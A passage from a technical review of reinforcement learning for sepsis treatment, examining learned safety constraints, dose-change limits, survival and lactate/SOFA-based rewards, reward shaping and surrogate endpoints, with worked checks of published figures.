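Because the sequence includes the previous dose, the network could in principle learn that a sudden change is worse than a steady high dose. However, each step's weight depends on the full sequence, including what happened afterward. A step's contribution to the total can therefore change during the stay, which is acceptable when reviewing past treatment but awkward for bedside warnings.

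The program also needs examples of treatment that breaks clinicians' unwritten rules, so that it can learn what they avoid. Fang and colleagues generate these with a second transformer, trained on the records to predict the next dose, state and reward. Its inputs include the total reward still to come. They give it a real patient's starting state and a very high target reward, and it produces ten steps, or 40 hours, of simulated treatment. They reason that treatment aimed at more reward than experts obtain will probably violate the constraints experts respect.

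Training then raises the cost of the simulated sequences and lowers the cost of the real ones, from 14,313 patients. Finally, a constrained learning algorithm trains a policy that keeps this learned cost within a limit.

The labels are the weak point because every simulated sequence counts as a violation, although Fang and colleagues report that most of the simulated doses were within the legal range and only some were inappropriate for the patient's state. Only 60% to 70% of the simulated values for gender and readmission were valid, so a network trained to separate simulated from real sequences could use such errors to recognise fake patients instead of learning to recognise dangerous doses. Raising the target reward from 1 to 50 should have produced clearer violations, but it barely changed how the resulting policies scored on a survivor-ranking measure.

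Fang and colleagues check the learned cost in two ways. The cost rises as SOFA and lactate get worse and as blood pressure and heart rate leave their normal ranges, and patients with a higher cost died more often. They take this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of treatment decisions. But a plain severity score would show the same two patterns, because sicker patients die more often under any treatment. A more direct test would be to change a single dose in a real record from 0.04 to 0.786 and see whether the cost goes up.

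### The claim of zero unsafe doses

For comparison, Fang and colleagues trained an unconstrained policy with deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that can choose any dose instead of one of five levels.

| Vasopressor, micrograms per kilogram per minute | Physicians | Unconstrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Change above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% |
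| Change above 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% |

They describe all these figures as proportions of recommended actions, but the unconstrained policy's rate of large changes is too high to be one. A change above 0.75 requires a dose above 0.75 before or after it, and each such dose can be part of at most two changes. If 7.44% of doses are that high, at most about 15% of decisions can involve large changes. The lower two rows would make sense as shares of patients, and 2.45% is close to the 2.6% of patients Jia and colleagues counted under clinicians.

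With the learned constraint, the rates of both high doses and large dose changes fell to 0%. However, the highest dose this policy recommended was 0.11 and its largest change was 0.10, so a jump of 0.75 could not occur. The policy met the limit by never recommending high doses, so the result does not show that it learned to change doses gradually.

Fang and colleagues call the policy with the written cost overly conservative and the one with the learned cost more appropriate. But they give the typical dose range as 0.1 to 0.2, and the learned-cost policy's maximum is near the bottom of that range. An ambulance crew following the Maine chart would exceed a dose of 0.11 within 15 minutes if the patient's pressure stayed low. Either policy would probably give too little vasopressor to a patient in severe shock.

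Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this one. They compared each policy's vasopressor doses with the clinicians' doses using the root-mean-square error, a typical difference that gives extra weight to large ones. The error was 0.32 for never giving the drug, 0.89 for always giving the maximum, and 1.13 for the policy with the learned constraint. Fang and colleagues attribute this distance to the policy being safer and more conservative. But if its doses never exceed 0.11, its error should be at most 0.43, which is 0.11 more than the error for never giving the drug. The two results must use different units or come from different policies, and the claim of zero unsafe doses is doubtful until someone explains which.

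### Safe practice or habit

Fang and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that clinicians' decisions are optimal, both in respecting constraints and in maximising reward. Without this assumption, we cannot tell whether a constraint learned from records reflects safe practice or habit, because both appear in the records as things clinicians regularly do or avoid.

If a unit always gives two litres of fluid before starting norepinephrine, its records will contain almost no early norepinephrine, so the learned cost would probably treat an early start as a violation. Researchers still disagree about whether earlier vasopressors help, but the learned constraint would enforce the unit's custom anyway.

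The learned cost can also be too permissive. Where clinicians often left very low blood pressure untreated, as in Festor and colleagues' scenario A, it would tend to classify every such decision as acceptable, including any mistakes.

The choice of reward makes the problem worse. Fang and colleagues reward improvement in the SOFA score, so anything clinicians do for another reason can end up in the learned constraint. They present this as an advantage because the constraint also responds to mean arterial pressure, compensating for gaps in the reward. But the constraint can also reflect staffing, drug shortages or a senior doctor's preference.

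How often clinicians do something isn't enough to show whether they do it for safety or out of habit. Records from several hospitals would help, since customs vary between hospitals more than the effects of norepinephrine do. A rule that the program learns separately at each hospital is more likely to concern safety, though hospitals can also share a bad habit. Clinicians could also review the learned rules, but the rules would have to be in a form they can read, and a transformer's weights are much harder to inspect than a limit of 0.75.

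### Limits on the patient's condition

A constraint can also apply to the patient's condition, for example by requiring enough oxygen in the blood. Such a limit is closer to what clinicians care about than a limit on doses, but it can't always be met. A policy can always recommend a smaller change of dose, whereas a patient may arrive with low oxygen or deteriorate even under the best treatment. If no policy can meet the limit, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until the reward hardly affects the policy.

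Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, combine limits of this kind with a guard against unfamiliar situations. Their method, OGSRL, appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It has two safety constraints:

- oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, of at least 92%
- urine output of at least 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour, a sign that the kidneys are working.

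Both constrain expected total cost, which is an average across patients, so a few patients could spend many hours below 92% if most others stayed above it.

Conservative Q-learning discourages treatments that are rare in the records, but a series of individually common treatments can still lead to a patient state that the records hardly contain, where the program's predictions are unreliable. OGSRL's guard therefore checks the combination of state and treatment. It estimates the density of recorded cases around each combination and counts the combination as unfamiliar if the density is below a threshold. Each unfamiliar combination adds to a further cost with its own budget.

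Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with the inverse of the SOFA score as the reward. They measured smoothness as the average change between consecutive doses.

| | Average change in vasopressor | Average change in fluids | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 4.34 | 648 | 6.32% |
| Safety constraints without the guard | 50.5 | 49,200 | not available |
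| Safety constraints with the guard | 4.34 | 647 | 1.38% |

(The vasopressor figures cannot be in micrograms per kilogram per minute, since 4.34 is more than four times the highest dose in the York data, so only the comparison between rows is informative.)

The guard brought average dose changes down to the clinicians' level without any explicit limit on them. This is encouraging, but a low average can still include large jumps. One change of 0.8 followed by seven of zero has the same average as eight changes of 0.1. The guard also cannot detect an abrupt change directly, because the 13 patient features include neither the previous vasopressor dose nor blood pressure. Yan and colleagues selected the time-varying measurements by their correlation with SOFA, which left both out. The guard can detect a dose that is unusual for a patient in a given condition, but not one that is far from the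 patient's current dose.

The contribution of the two physiological constraints is less clear. The full method reduced low urine output more than any other policy in the comparison and had the second-largest reduction in low oxygen, but a policy with the guard and no physiological constraints also reduced both.

The 1.38% mortality estimate comes from a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar past cases. The policy was trained in the same kind of simulator, so it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how many real patients would die.

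Yan and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, a policy that meets the constraints in their model stays in familiar territory and keeps within its safety budgets for real patients. The proof makes several assumptions:

- the records are numerous and representative of the patients the policy will treat
- the probabilities of moving between states vary smoothly
- the optimiser finds a nearly optimal policy with some budget to spare.

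It also covers a guard built from polynomials, while the experiments used a density estimate that is easier to compute.

The resulting bounds are of little practical use for stays of this length. One part of the error bound covers the period after the policy may have left situations like those in the records. With γ = 0.99 and 20 decisions, the length of the longest records, that part alone is about 8,200 times the largest possible cost of a single decision. The discounted total cost cannot exceed 100 times that amount, so the bound excludes no possible value. A version of the proof written for short stays might give a tighter bound.

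The formula for how much data the guard needs also looks wrong in the May 2025 preprint. For 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, it gives only 16 recorded combinations, which is implausibly few for 13 patient features and two treatments. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result for estimating a proportion, gives about 23,000, so the preprint's formula may have a square in the wrong place.

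### Capping lactate between decisions

A patient's condition can also change between decisions, and a policy that acts every four hours does not monitor those changes. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, require lactate to stay below 8.5 mmol/L throughout treatment. Their constraint limits the probability that a patient ever crosses this cap, so a patient who crosses it repeatedly counts once, and other patients' low lactate levels do not offset the crossing.

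The policy chooses both the treatment and the time until the next check, and the number of checks is capped. At each check, it leaves a margin for how far the patient could deteriorate before the next one. Suppose lactate must not exceed 8.5 mmol/L and can rise by at most 0.5 mmol/L an hour. If lactate is 7.0, the next check must come within three hours, and if it is 8.0, within one hour.

Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough margin at every check keeps the patient under the cap between checks, with a probability the designer chooses. For an overall risk of 5% and eight checks, each interval may contribute about 0.6%. The proof divides this equally between the risk of failing to keep the margin and the risk of an unexpectedly large disturbance, meaning anything that affects the patient unpredictably. If the designer knows only the average size of the disturbances, the margin has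 to allow for one 320 times the average. This could easily rule out every treatment, but knowing more about the disturbances allows a smaller margin.

The experiments used a constant margin instead, because a variable one made training unstable. They ran in a simulator of a single patient that Wang and colleagues built from MIMIC-III data. The table shows the percentage of runs that were safe when the policy had eight checks, with 500 runs per entry.

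| Learning algorithm | Policy chooses when to check | Equally spaced checks |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, with the lactate constraint | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO, with the lactate constraint | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC, without the constraint | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO, without the constraint | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Neither the constraint nor the flexible timing was enough alone. This supports the clinical intuition that an unstable patient needs more frequent attention, and suggests that a safety constraint that would otherwise work can fail on a fixed four-hour schedule. Wang and colleagues say they measured safety after a critical time, which their charts place at 20 hours. The 100% figure may therefore leave out the early hours of treatment, which the constraint is supposed to cover.

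The lactate cap of 8.5 mmol/L is also very high. Wang and colleagues note that lactate above 2 is abnormal and that values above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality, and they acknowledge that 8.5 needs more clinical justification. Lactate averaged 6.23 in the runs that were all safe. A cap like this can prevent extreme values, but it doesn't favor a lactate of 3 over 6, so the policy still needs a treatment goal.

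The guarantee also assumes that the policy has the patient's full state at every check and that treatment starts immediately. In practice, measuring lactate requires a blood sample, and the result takes time to arrive. The experiments trained the policy in the simulator, so learning it from old records with gaps remains future work.

### No worse than clinicians on any objective

Someone has to choose a threshold for each of these limits. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021) instead use the existing policy as the standard. Their method looks for a new policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the existing one on each objective. Users can specify which objectives they most want to improve. They tested the method on an artificial grid world and on fluid and vasopressor dosing in sepsis.

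A rule against getting worse on any objective would be stricter than the York requirement to stay close to clinician practice, if large dose jumps were one of the objectives. Jia and colleagues accepted a modified policy that still made large jumps in more patients than clinicians did. The rule would exclude that policy however many lives it seemed to save.

The guarantee assumes a limited number of distinct states and a known baseline policy. Hospital records contain the clinicians' decisions but not the probabilities behind them, so researchers have to estimate the baseline. Errors in that estimate weaken the guarantee. It is also hard to be confident that a policy is no worse than the baseline on rare events such as large jumps.

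The comparison is again between averages, so a policy could do better overall but worse for a particular group of patients. Clinicians' mistakes also become part of the minimum standard, so a policy that left very low blood pressure untreated as often as clinicians did in scenario A would still meet it.

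## Survival and health markers as reward signals

Dose limits rule out some treatments, and the reward determines which of the remaining ones a policy recommends. To meet the York requirement R2, a designer can base the reward on survival alone or on both survival and health markers.

### One reward at the end of a stay

Survival is the purpose of sepsis treatment, and it is hard to mismeasure. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes all-or-nothing rewards as simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on SOFA. But all-or-nothing rewards are sparse because they come only at the end, so a program needs more data and estimates of a policy's value become less certain.

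The invented patient with three treatment decisions shows why. The patient survived, which gives a reward of +15, so with γ = 0.99 the return is 14.70 from 08:00, 14.85 from noon and 15 from 16:00. Suppose the fluids at 08:00 saved the patient, the noon dose made no difference and the 16:00 dose did slight harm. All three treatments still get nearly full credit. If the patient had died of a second infection, all three would get nearly full blame. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

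A program can separate good doses from bad ones only by comparing many similar patients. Suppose 80% of them survive on one dose and 81% on another. The better dose raises the expected return by 0.3, but the returns of individual patients have a standard deviation of about 12. Under the usual sample-size formula (5% significance, 80% power), detecting this difference requires about 25,000 patients on each dose. The York team trained on 20,938 patients in total, spread over 25 actions. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would require only about 1,000 patients per dose, but a single four-hour decision probably seldom changes survival by that much.

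Shorter time steps spread the same reward over more decisions. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) divided the stays of 18,472 patients into about 2.6 million hourly steps, an average of 141 per stay, and only 0.07% of the states were deaths. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 141 steps away is discounted to about a quarter of its value.

Survival also treats all survivors alike. A patient who walks home and one who leaves hospital dependent on dialysis both earn +15.

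### Faster feedback from markers

Lactate and SOFA can change within hours, before later events obscure a dose's effect, so a marker can give the program some feedback on each decision separately. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines many measurements into one marker, the predicted risk of death. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death between one set of observations and the next. If the predicted risk falls from 20% to 15%, the reward is about 0.35.

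*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* objects to rewards of this kind because the likelihood of death may differ under the new policy. A risk model trained on clinicians' patients might rate low blood pressure as fairly safe because clinicians usually corrected it. That rating would be wrong for a policy that did not correct it.

Laboratory markers are also measured less often than the formulas imply. In *The Health Gym*, Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022) built synthetic records to mirror those of 3,910 real patients with acute low blood pressure. Only 3% of the hourly entries contain a new lactate measurement. At that rate, about 12% of four-hour windows would contain one, although staff may well test patients with sepsis more often.

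Researchers commonly fill gaps in marker data by repeating the last known value, as Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. If the lactate column then reads 4.2, 4.2, 4.2 and 2.8, the last treatment gets all the credit for the fall, even if the first one caused it. Markers therefore only reduce the credit-assignment problem.

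### The reward of Raghu and colleagues

The best-known reward of this kind comes from Raghu and colleagues. Besides +15 for survival and −15 for death, each step earns

r = −0.025 × [SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] − 0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 × tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

The dash marks the value at the next step, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For example, tanh(0.3) is 0.29, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(4) is 0.999. Raghu and colleagues used it because the largest lactate changes were far larger than the average. It caps the lactate reward for one step at 2 in either direction, so no single step outweighs the final reward of ±15.

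Between 08:00 and noon, the invented patient's SOFA score stays at 8, which subtracts 0.025 from the reward. Lactate falls from 4.2 to 3.9, which adds 2 × 0.29 = 0.58. The 08:00 treatment therefore receives a reward of about +0.56 within four hours. Over the next four hours, SOFA falls to 7 and lactate to 2.8, so the reward for the noon treatment is 0.125 + 1.60, or about +1.73.

Nearly all of this comes from lactate. A fall of 1 mmol/L in one step adds 1.52 to the reward, about as much as a fall of 12 points in SOFA, which has a maximum of 24. The formula subtracts the same 0.025 when SOFA stays at 20 as when it stays at 2, although Raghu and colleagues describe their function as penalising high SOFA scores.

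Later work has reused the formula widely. *Sepsis World Model* (2019), a simulator built from hospital records, uses it for one of its reward functions, and *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same form with weights set by clinicians.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping rewards of one particular form never change which policy is best. *medR* (2026) gives the form as

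F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number, such as a rough health score. Over a stay of n steps, with the usual discounting, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero once the stay is over, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some decision problems.

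The ideal potential is the value of the state, as *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) explains. Suppose the best policy would earn 9 from the patient's present state, with no discounting. A dose that leads to another state worth 9 earns a shaping reward of 0, while one that leads to a state worth 6 earns −3, so the program gets feedback on each dose before the end of the stay. Nobody knows the true values in advance, so the study used total damage to a simulated sepsis patient as a substitute. If the shaping reward has the right form, a poor substitute slows learning but does not change the best policy.

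The theorem does not cover the reward used by Raghu and colleagues. The reward's middle term comes close, since it is the change in a potential of −0.125 × SOFA and lacks only the factor γ. With γ = 0.99 and a SOFA score of 8, omitting γ changes the term by 0.01 per step.

The other two terms don't correspond to any potential. A patient who stays at SOFA 8 for two steps receives a net penalty of 0.05, while one who goes from 8 to 9 and back receives none, although both end where they started. That discrepancy is tiny, but the lactate term produces a much larger one.

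Leaving the best policy unchanged is desirable only if survival is the only goal. *medR* makes this point and uses potentials to build a new reward instead of preserving the old one. A designer who cares how well survivors recover may want markers to change the policy. But Raghu and colleagues' stated objective was to improve survival, so for them any such change is a side effect.

### The lactate loop

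Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four.

| Lactate | Reward from the lactate term |
|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | −2.00 |
| 6 to 5 | +1.52 |
| 5 to 4 | +1.52 |
| 4 to 3 | +1.52 |
| 3 to 2 | +1.52 |
| Total | +4.09 |

If a patient's lactate rises by 4 at once and then falls by 1 four times, it returns to its starting level, yet the policy gains about 4.1 points. (If SOFA stays constant above zero, the small penalty for that reduces the total to 3.97.) The policy gains points because the cap limits the penalty for the sudden rise to 2 but has much less effect on the reward for the gradual fall. If lactate instead rises by 1 four times and then falls by 4 at once, the policy loses 4.1 points.

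The rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so one loop is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by about 14 percentage points. Three loops would fit into 60 hours and, ignoring discounting, would be worth 41 percentage points.

Trained policies do not necessarily exploit this flaw in the incentive. A policy could do so only if a treatment raised lactate sharply and then let it clear slowly, and if the records contained enough examples of that treatment.

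A more likely problem is that the reward depends on how often staff measure lactate. If lactate falls steadily from 6 to 2 over four windows and staff test it in each one, the total reward is 6.09. If they test it only at the end, the record shows a single fall of 4 and the total reward is 2.00. Treatments common in closely monitored patients would therefore look better than they are.

Both problems disappear if the designer applies the cap to the lactate level instead of its change. Ignoring discounting, a potential of −2 × tanh(lactate/4) lowers the reward by 0.89 when lactate rises from 2 to 6 and raises it by 0.89 when lactate falls back to 2, regardless of the number of steps or tests. The designer can also avoid the loop by removing lactate from the reward and using it only as a limit, as in the method that caps it at 8.5 mmol/L.

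### How SOFA counts the vasopressor dose

SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. For the circulation, the points depend on blood pressure and on the drugs supporting it. For a patient whose only vasopressor is norepinephrine, they are:

| Circulation | Points |
|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure of 70 or more, no vasopressor | 0 |
| Mean arterial pressure below 70, no vasopressor | 1 |
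| Norepinephrine up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 3 |
| Norepinephrine above 0.1 | 4 |

The SOFA score counts vasopressor dose and gives two points for certain other drugs. Kuo and colleagues left SOFA out of their sepsis data because anyone can calculate it from the other variables, which include the highest vasopressor dose in each window. SOFA-2, the 2025 revision, has different dose thresholds but still counts the dose.

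This makes sense in a measure of illness, since a patient who needs norepinephrine is sicker than one who does not. In a reward, it means the policy is scored partly on its own action. At noon the invented patient has a pressure of 60 and no vasopressor, which gives 1 point. Starting the drug at 0.04 raises this to 3 points, even if the pressure returns to normal and every other organ stays the same.

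The score also does not encourage gradual dosing above 0.1. Going from no drug to 0.135 adds 3 points, and so does going from no drug to 0.786. Stopping a dose of 0.786 at once removes 4 points if the pressure is still above 70 when the score is taken. A reward based on SOFA therefore discourages starting the drug, does not penalise further increases above 0.1, and can favour abrupt withdrawal.

How much this distortion matters depends on the weight given to SOFA. Three SOFA points reduce the reward by only 0.375 under the formula of Raghu and colleagues, but by 1.8 in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which weights each point at 0.6. The distortion is greatest when SOFA makes up the whole reward, as in the tests of OGSRL, the method that guards against unfamiliar situations.

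A designer can leave the cardiovascular component out of SOFA and penalize drug use separately. The sepsis reward in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a smoothed version of SOFA with a separate penalty for needlessly aggressive vasopressor use. *Precision medicine as a control problem* likewise subtracts a penalty based on the amount of drug given. A separate penalty has an explicit weight, so it is harder to overlook than the one built into SOFA. Neither penalty depends on how suddenly the dose changes, so a limit on dose changes would still be needed.

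### What a marker is worth

Most studies add rewards for health markers to rewards for survival, so their designers must decide how much survival a better marker is worth. Dividing each marker's reward by the difference between the rewards for survival and death makes these choices comparable across studies. The table gives the increase in survival probability, in percentage points, that would earn the same reward as the marker's improvement.

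| Reward | Final reward | SOFA falls by 1 | Lactate falls by 1 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | ±15 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* | ±25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | ±24 | 1.25 | not rewarded |

(The second formula, as printed, subtracts the new lactate value from itself. This is presumably a misprint for the change in lactate, which the table assumes.)

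The value assigned to one SOFA point varies fivefold across the three rewards. Raghu and colleagues chose their constants after trying several, and the constants in the second reward were chosen the same way. Wu and colleagues took theirs from earlier work and list the reward as a limitation of their study.

The second reward also subtracts 0.1 for every point of SOFA at every step. With γ = 0.99, postponing death by one step reduces the −25 penalty for death by about 0.25, but an extra step with a SOFA score of 8 subtracts 0.8. If such a patient is going to die anyway, the return is higher when death comes sooner. The corresponding penalty in Raghu and colleagues' formula is too small to have this effect.

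Adding health markers to the reward with a badly chosen weight can produce a worse policy than rewarding survival alone. Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, tested this in a simple sepsis simulator that gives +100 for discharge and −100 for death. They withheld this final reward from 90% of simulated patients to imitate the difficulty of observing outcomes in real records. With a weight of 0.1 on the vital signs, ordinary Q-learning did about as well as their own method. Raising the weight to 1 reduced the average return from 2 to −8, below the return from rewarding survival alone. They could measure this drop by running the policy in the simulator, which nobody can do with old records.

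### Using markers only to prune treatments

Shirali and colleagues use markers only to discard poor treatments, so they don't have to settle on one weight. In the first stage, a network estimates a separate Q-value for each of five rewards: survival, and the change in SOFA and in lactate over one and two steps. For each patient state, the program draws at least 75 random sets of weights. With each set it picks one treatment, favouring those with a high weighted Q-value, and it discards any treatment it never picks.

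In the second stage, a new network learns from survival alone and chooses among the remaining treatments. The same restriction applies to the training target, as it should with any action mask. Markers therefore affect which treatments are available but not how the program ranks them.

Shirali and colleagues tested the method on 20,912 stays from MIMIC-III, with a reward of +100 for patients who lived at least 90 days and −100 for the others. All four policies in the table used conservative Q-learning with the same setting. The ± figures are standard errors over ten training runs.

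| Pruning | Treatments left, of 25 | Clinician's treatment still available | Estimated value | Same treatment as clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 100% | 14 ± 18 | 10.4% |
| Light | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 | 11.3% |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 | 15.6% |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 | 22.1% |

The clinicians' value was 51.9. With these rewards and no discounting, this corresponds to 76% survival, and a value of 66 corresponds to 83%. The standard error of 19 corresponds to nearly ten percentage points of survival, so the advantage over clinicians could easily be due to chance. The improvement over no pruning is more convincing because the estimates rise at every level.

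The best result came from strict pruning, which removed the clinician's actual choice in half of all decisions. Four treatments selected at random would have included that choice only 16% of the time, so the pruning isn't arbitrary. It mainly removed extreme doses and odd combinations, such as a high vasopressor dose with little fluid. But some of the discarded choices must have been sound. Shirali and colleagues also warn that their estimate is biased towards policies that resemble clinicians', and the policies with higher estimated values in the table also resemble clinicians' more closely.

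Pruning also leaves some risk that misleading markers will reduce survival. If a treatment saves lives but raises lactate at first, the program may discard it in the first stage, and the second stage cannot bring it back. Including survival among the five first-stage rewards lowers this risk.

A designer could combine marker pruning with a dose-change limit, since both remove actions. But pruning leaves only four treatments on average, and the limit might remove those too. The program would then need a rule for which restriction to relax.

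### Survival as a probability

Nanayakkara keeps survival as the only goal but gives the program more information about it at each step. A separate network estimates the hazard h(s, a), the probability that the patient dies within the next step after treatment a in state s. The value of a treatment is then

Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

with a value of 1 for a patient who leaves intensive care alive and 0 for one who dies. The factor 1 − h takes the place of γ. If the hazards over a patient's last three steps are 2%, 1% and 1%, the value at the start is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.96. In principle a doctor can read it as a 96% chance of leaving intensive care alive, whereas a Q-value of 9.4 that mixes survival, SOFA and lactate has no such reading.

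Nanayakkara compared this method with ordinary rewards of +1 and −1, using the same learning algorithm, and rescaled both sets of values to a 0–1 range. For patients within 24 hours of death, the ordinary method still gave a median value above 0.75. The survival method clearly separated these patients from those who lived.

The comparison somewhat favours the survival method, because its hazard network had already learned to recognise imminent death. Nanayakkara also points out that a policy depends on how treatments rank, so it can be right even when all its values are too high. The probabilities also need checking, because deaths were so rare that Nanayakkara oversampled them to train the hazard network. Without a correction for this, the network would overestimate the risk of death and the 96% would be too low.

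### Rewards learned from judgments of care

Researchers can also learn the reward from judgments of how well patients did. Tan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score each stay from its discharge summary, in which doctors describe the whole course of the patient's illness. Scores ranged from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. On a sample of 150 summaries, the model agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

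A second network then learned a reward for each combination of patient state and treatment. Training compared pairs of stays and adjusted the network to give the higher-scoring stay a larger total reward. It gave more weight to pairs whose scores were further apart or whose summaries contained more information about sepsis care.

This distinguishes good survivals from poor ones but gives only one judgment per stay. The network has to divide that judgment among the decisions made during the stay, so the credit-assignment problem arises in learning the reward instead of the policy.

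Because the learned reward depends directly on the treatment, it can also reflect clinicians' tendency to give sicker patients higher doses. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, it penalised higher doses of both fluids and vasopressors. This penalty may be medically sound, or it may arise because patients who needed high doses recovered less well for reasons the recorded measurements did not capture.

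*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) instead adds a judgment of each decision to the reward. Two programs take turns citing patient measurements, each in support of a different treatment. A judge model, trained on preferences between pairs of treatments, decides which treatment the evidence supports better. The policy receives a bonus when the judge prefers its treatment to that of an ordinary policy. The judge strongly favoured the resulting policies, and their estimated performance hardly fell. But the policies were trained to obtain the judge's approval, so that approval is weak evidence that a doctor would approve.

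### How far the reward changes the policy

To measure how much the reward matters, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. Tan and colleagues did this with 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. They first calculated the total that real patients would have received under each reward and correlated these totals with the patients' actual outcomes. A correlation of 1 or −1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation.

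| Reward | Days free of organ support | Time until shock resolved | Death | Vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.15 |
| Survival, SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | −0.08 |
| Survival and vital signs (NEWS2 score) | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| Learned from discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.30 |

Adding SOFA and lactate to a survival reward made it track recovery slightly less well, although they are included mainly to measure recovery. The reward learned from summaries tracked recovery best and death a little less well. The language model's instructions gave this reward some advantage by telling the model to consider organ failure and where the patient went after discharge.

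Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm and settings. They measured how far clinicians' doses had differed from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients with larger differences did worse. Each standard deviation increase in this difference was associated with about 65% higher odds of death for the rewards based on survival alone and on survival with SOFA and lactate, and 62% higher odds for the learned reward, so the choice of reward made almost no difference on this measure.

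The learned reward did better on recovery. Each standard deviation of disagreement with its policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support, the largest difference for any reward. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, but the effects were smaller.

However, a policy that never recommended treatment could also do well on this test. Its disagreement with clinicians would equal the amount of treatment they gave, and patients who get more treatment tend to be sicker and need organ support for longer. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, which removes only part of this effect. Their policy favoured minimal treatment for milder cases, so some of its advantage may come from recommending low doses. They describe all these results as associations, not as effects of following a policy.

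Other comparisons suggest that the goal does change what a policy recommends. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues trained some policies to reduce mortality and others to correct an immediate disturbance of the circulation. The policies trained on the short-term goal, which is closer to current guidelines, were more similar to clinicians' actions. That makes them easier for a doctor to accept but does not show that they save more patients.

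When designers compare rewards, the differences in results also have to be larger than the differences between training runs. Nanayakkara found that, with every method tested, the recommended treatments varied from one pass through the data to the next, and averaged three versions of each network to reduce this variation. Designers therefore need several training runs with each reward.

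## When a marker improves and survival does not

Designers who reward a policy for lowering lactate or the SOFA score assume that treatments which improve the marker also help the patient. Medical researchers make the same assumption when they use a surrogate endpoint, a marker used in place of the outcome to judge a treatment. Surrogates make trials faster and smaller, because blood pressure responds within minutes while survival takes weeks to establish. Several randomised trials in intensive care have measured both a marker and survival, and the two often gave different results.

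### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* what a marker has to do to replace an outcome. A test of whether a treatment changes the marker must also be a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. If A is the treatment, M the marker and Y the outcome, the central condition is

P(Y | M, A) = P(Y | M)

In words, once we know a patient's marker, also knowing the treatment does not improve our prediction of survival. The marker must also predict survival, but that alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. Each row describes 100 patients, and the marker is whether mean arterial pressure reaches 65 mmHg.

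| Treatment | Reach 65 | Do not reach 65 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 50 patients, 20% die | 50 patients, 60% die | 40 |
| Drug 1 | 75 patients, 20% die | 25 patients, 60% die | 30 |
| Drug 2, which also damages the heart | 75 patients, 35% die | 25 patients, 75% die | 45 |

Both drugs bring the same number of patients to the target. Drug 1 meets the condition and prevents ten deaths, while drug 2 violates it and causes five. In all three rows, patients who reach 65 are much more likely to live, so a strong correlation between the marker and survival cannot distinguish the two drugs.

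The condition applies to a particular comparison of treatments, so a marker that works for one drug may fail for another. With 25 possible actions there are 300 pairs of treatments, and the marker must rank every pair correctly if it is the learned policy's only reward. The condition is also hard to confirm, because a trial that finds no difference between treatments at the same marker level may have been too small to detect one.

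### Three ways a marker can mislead

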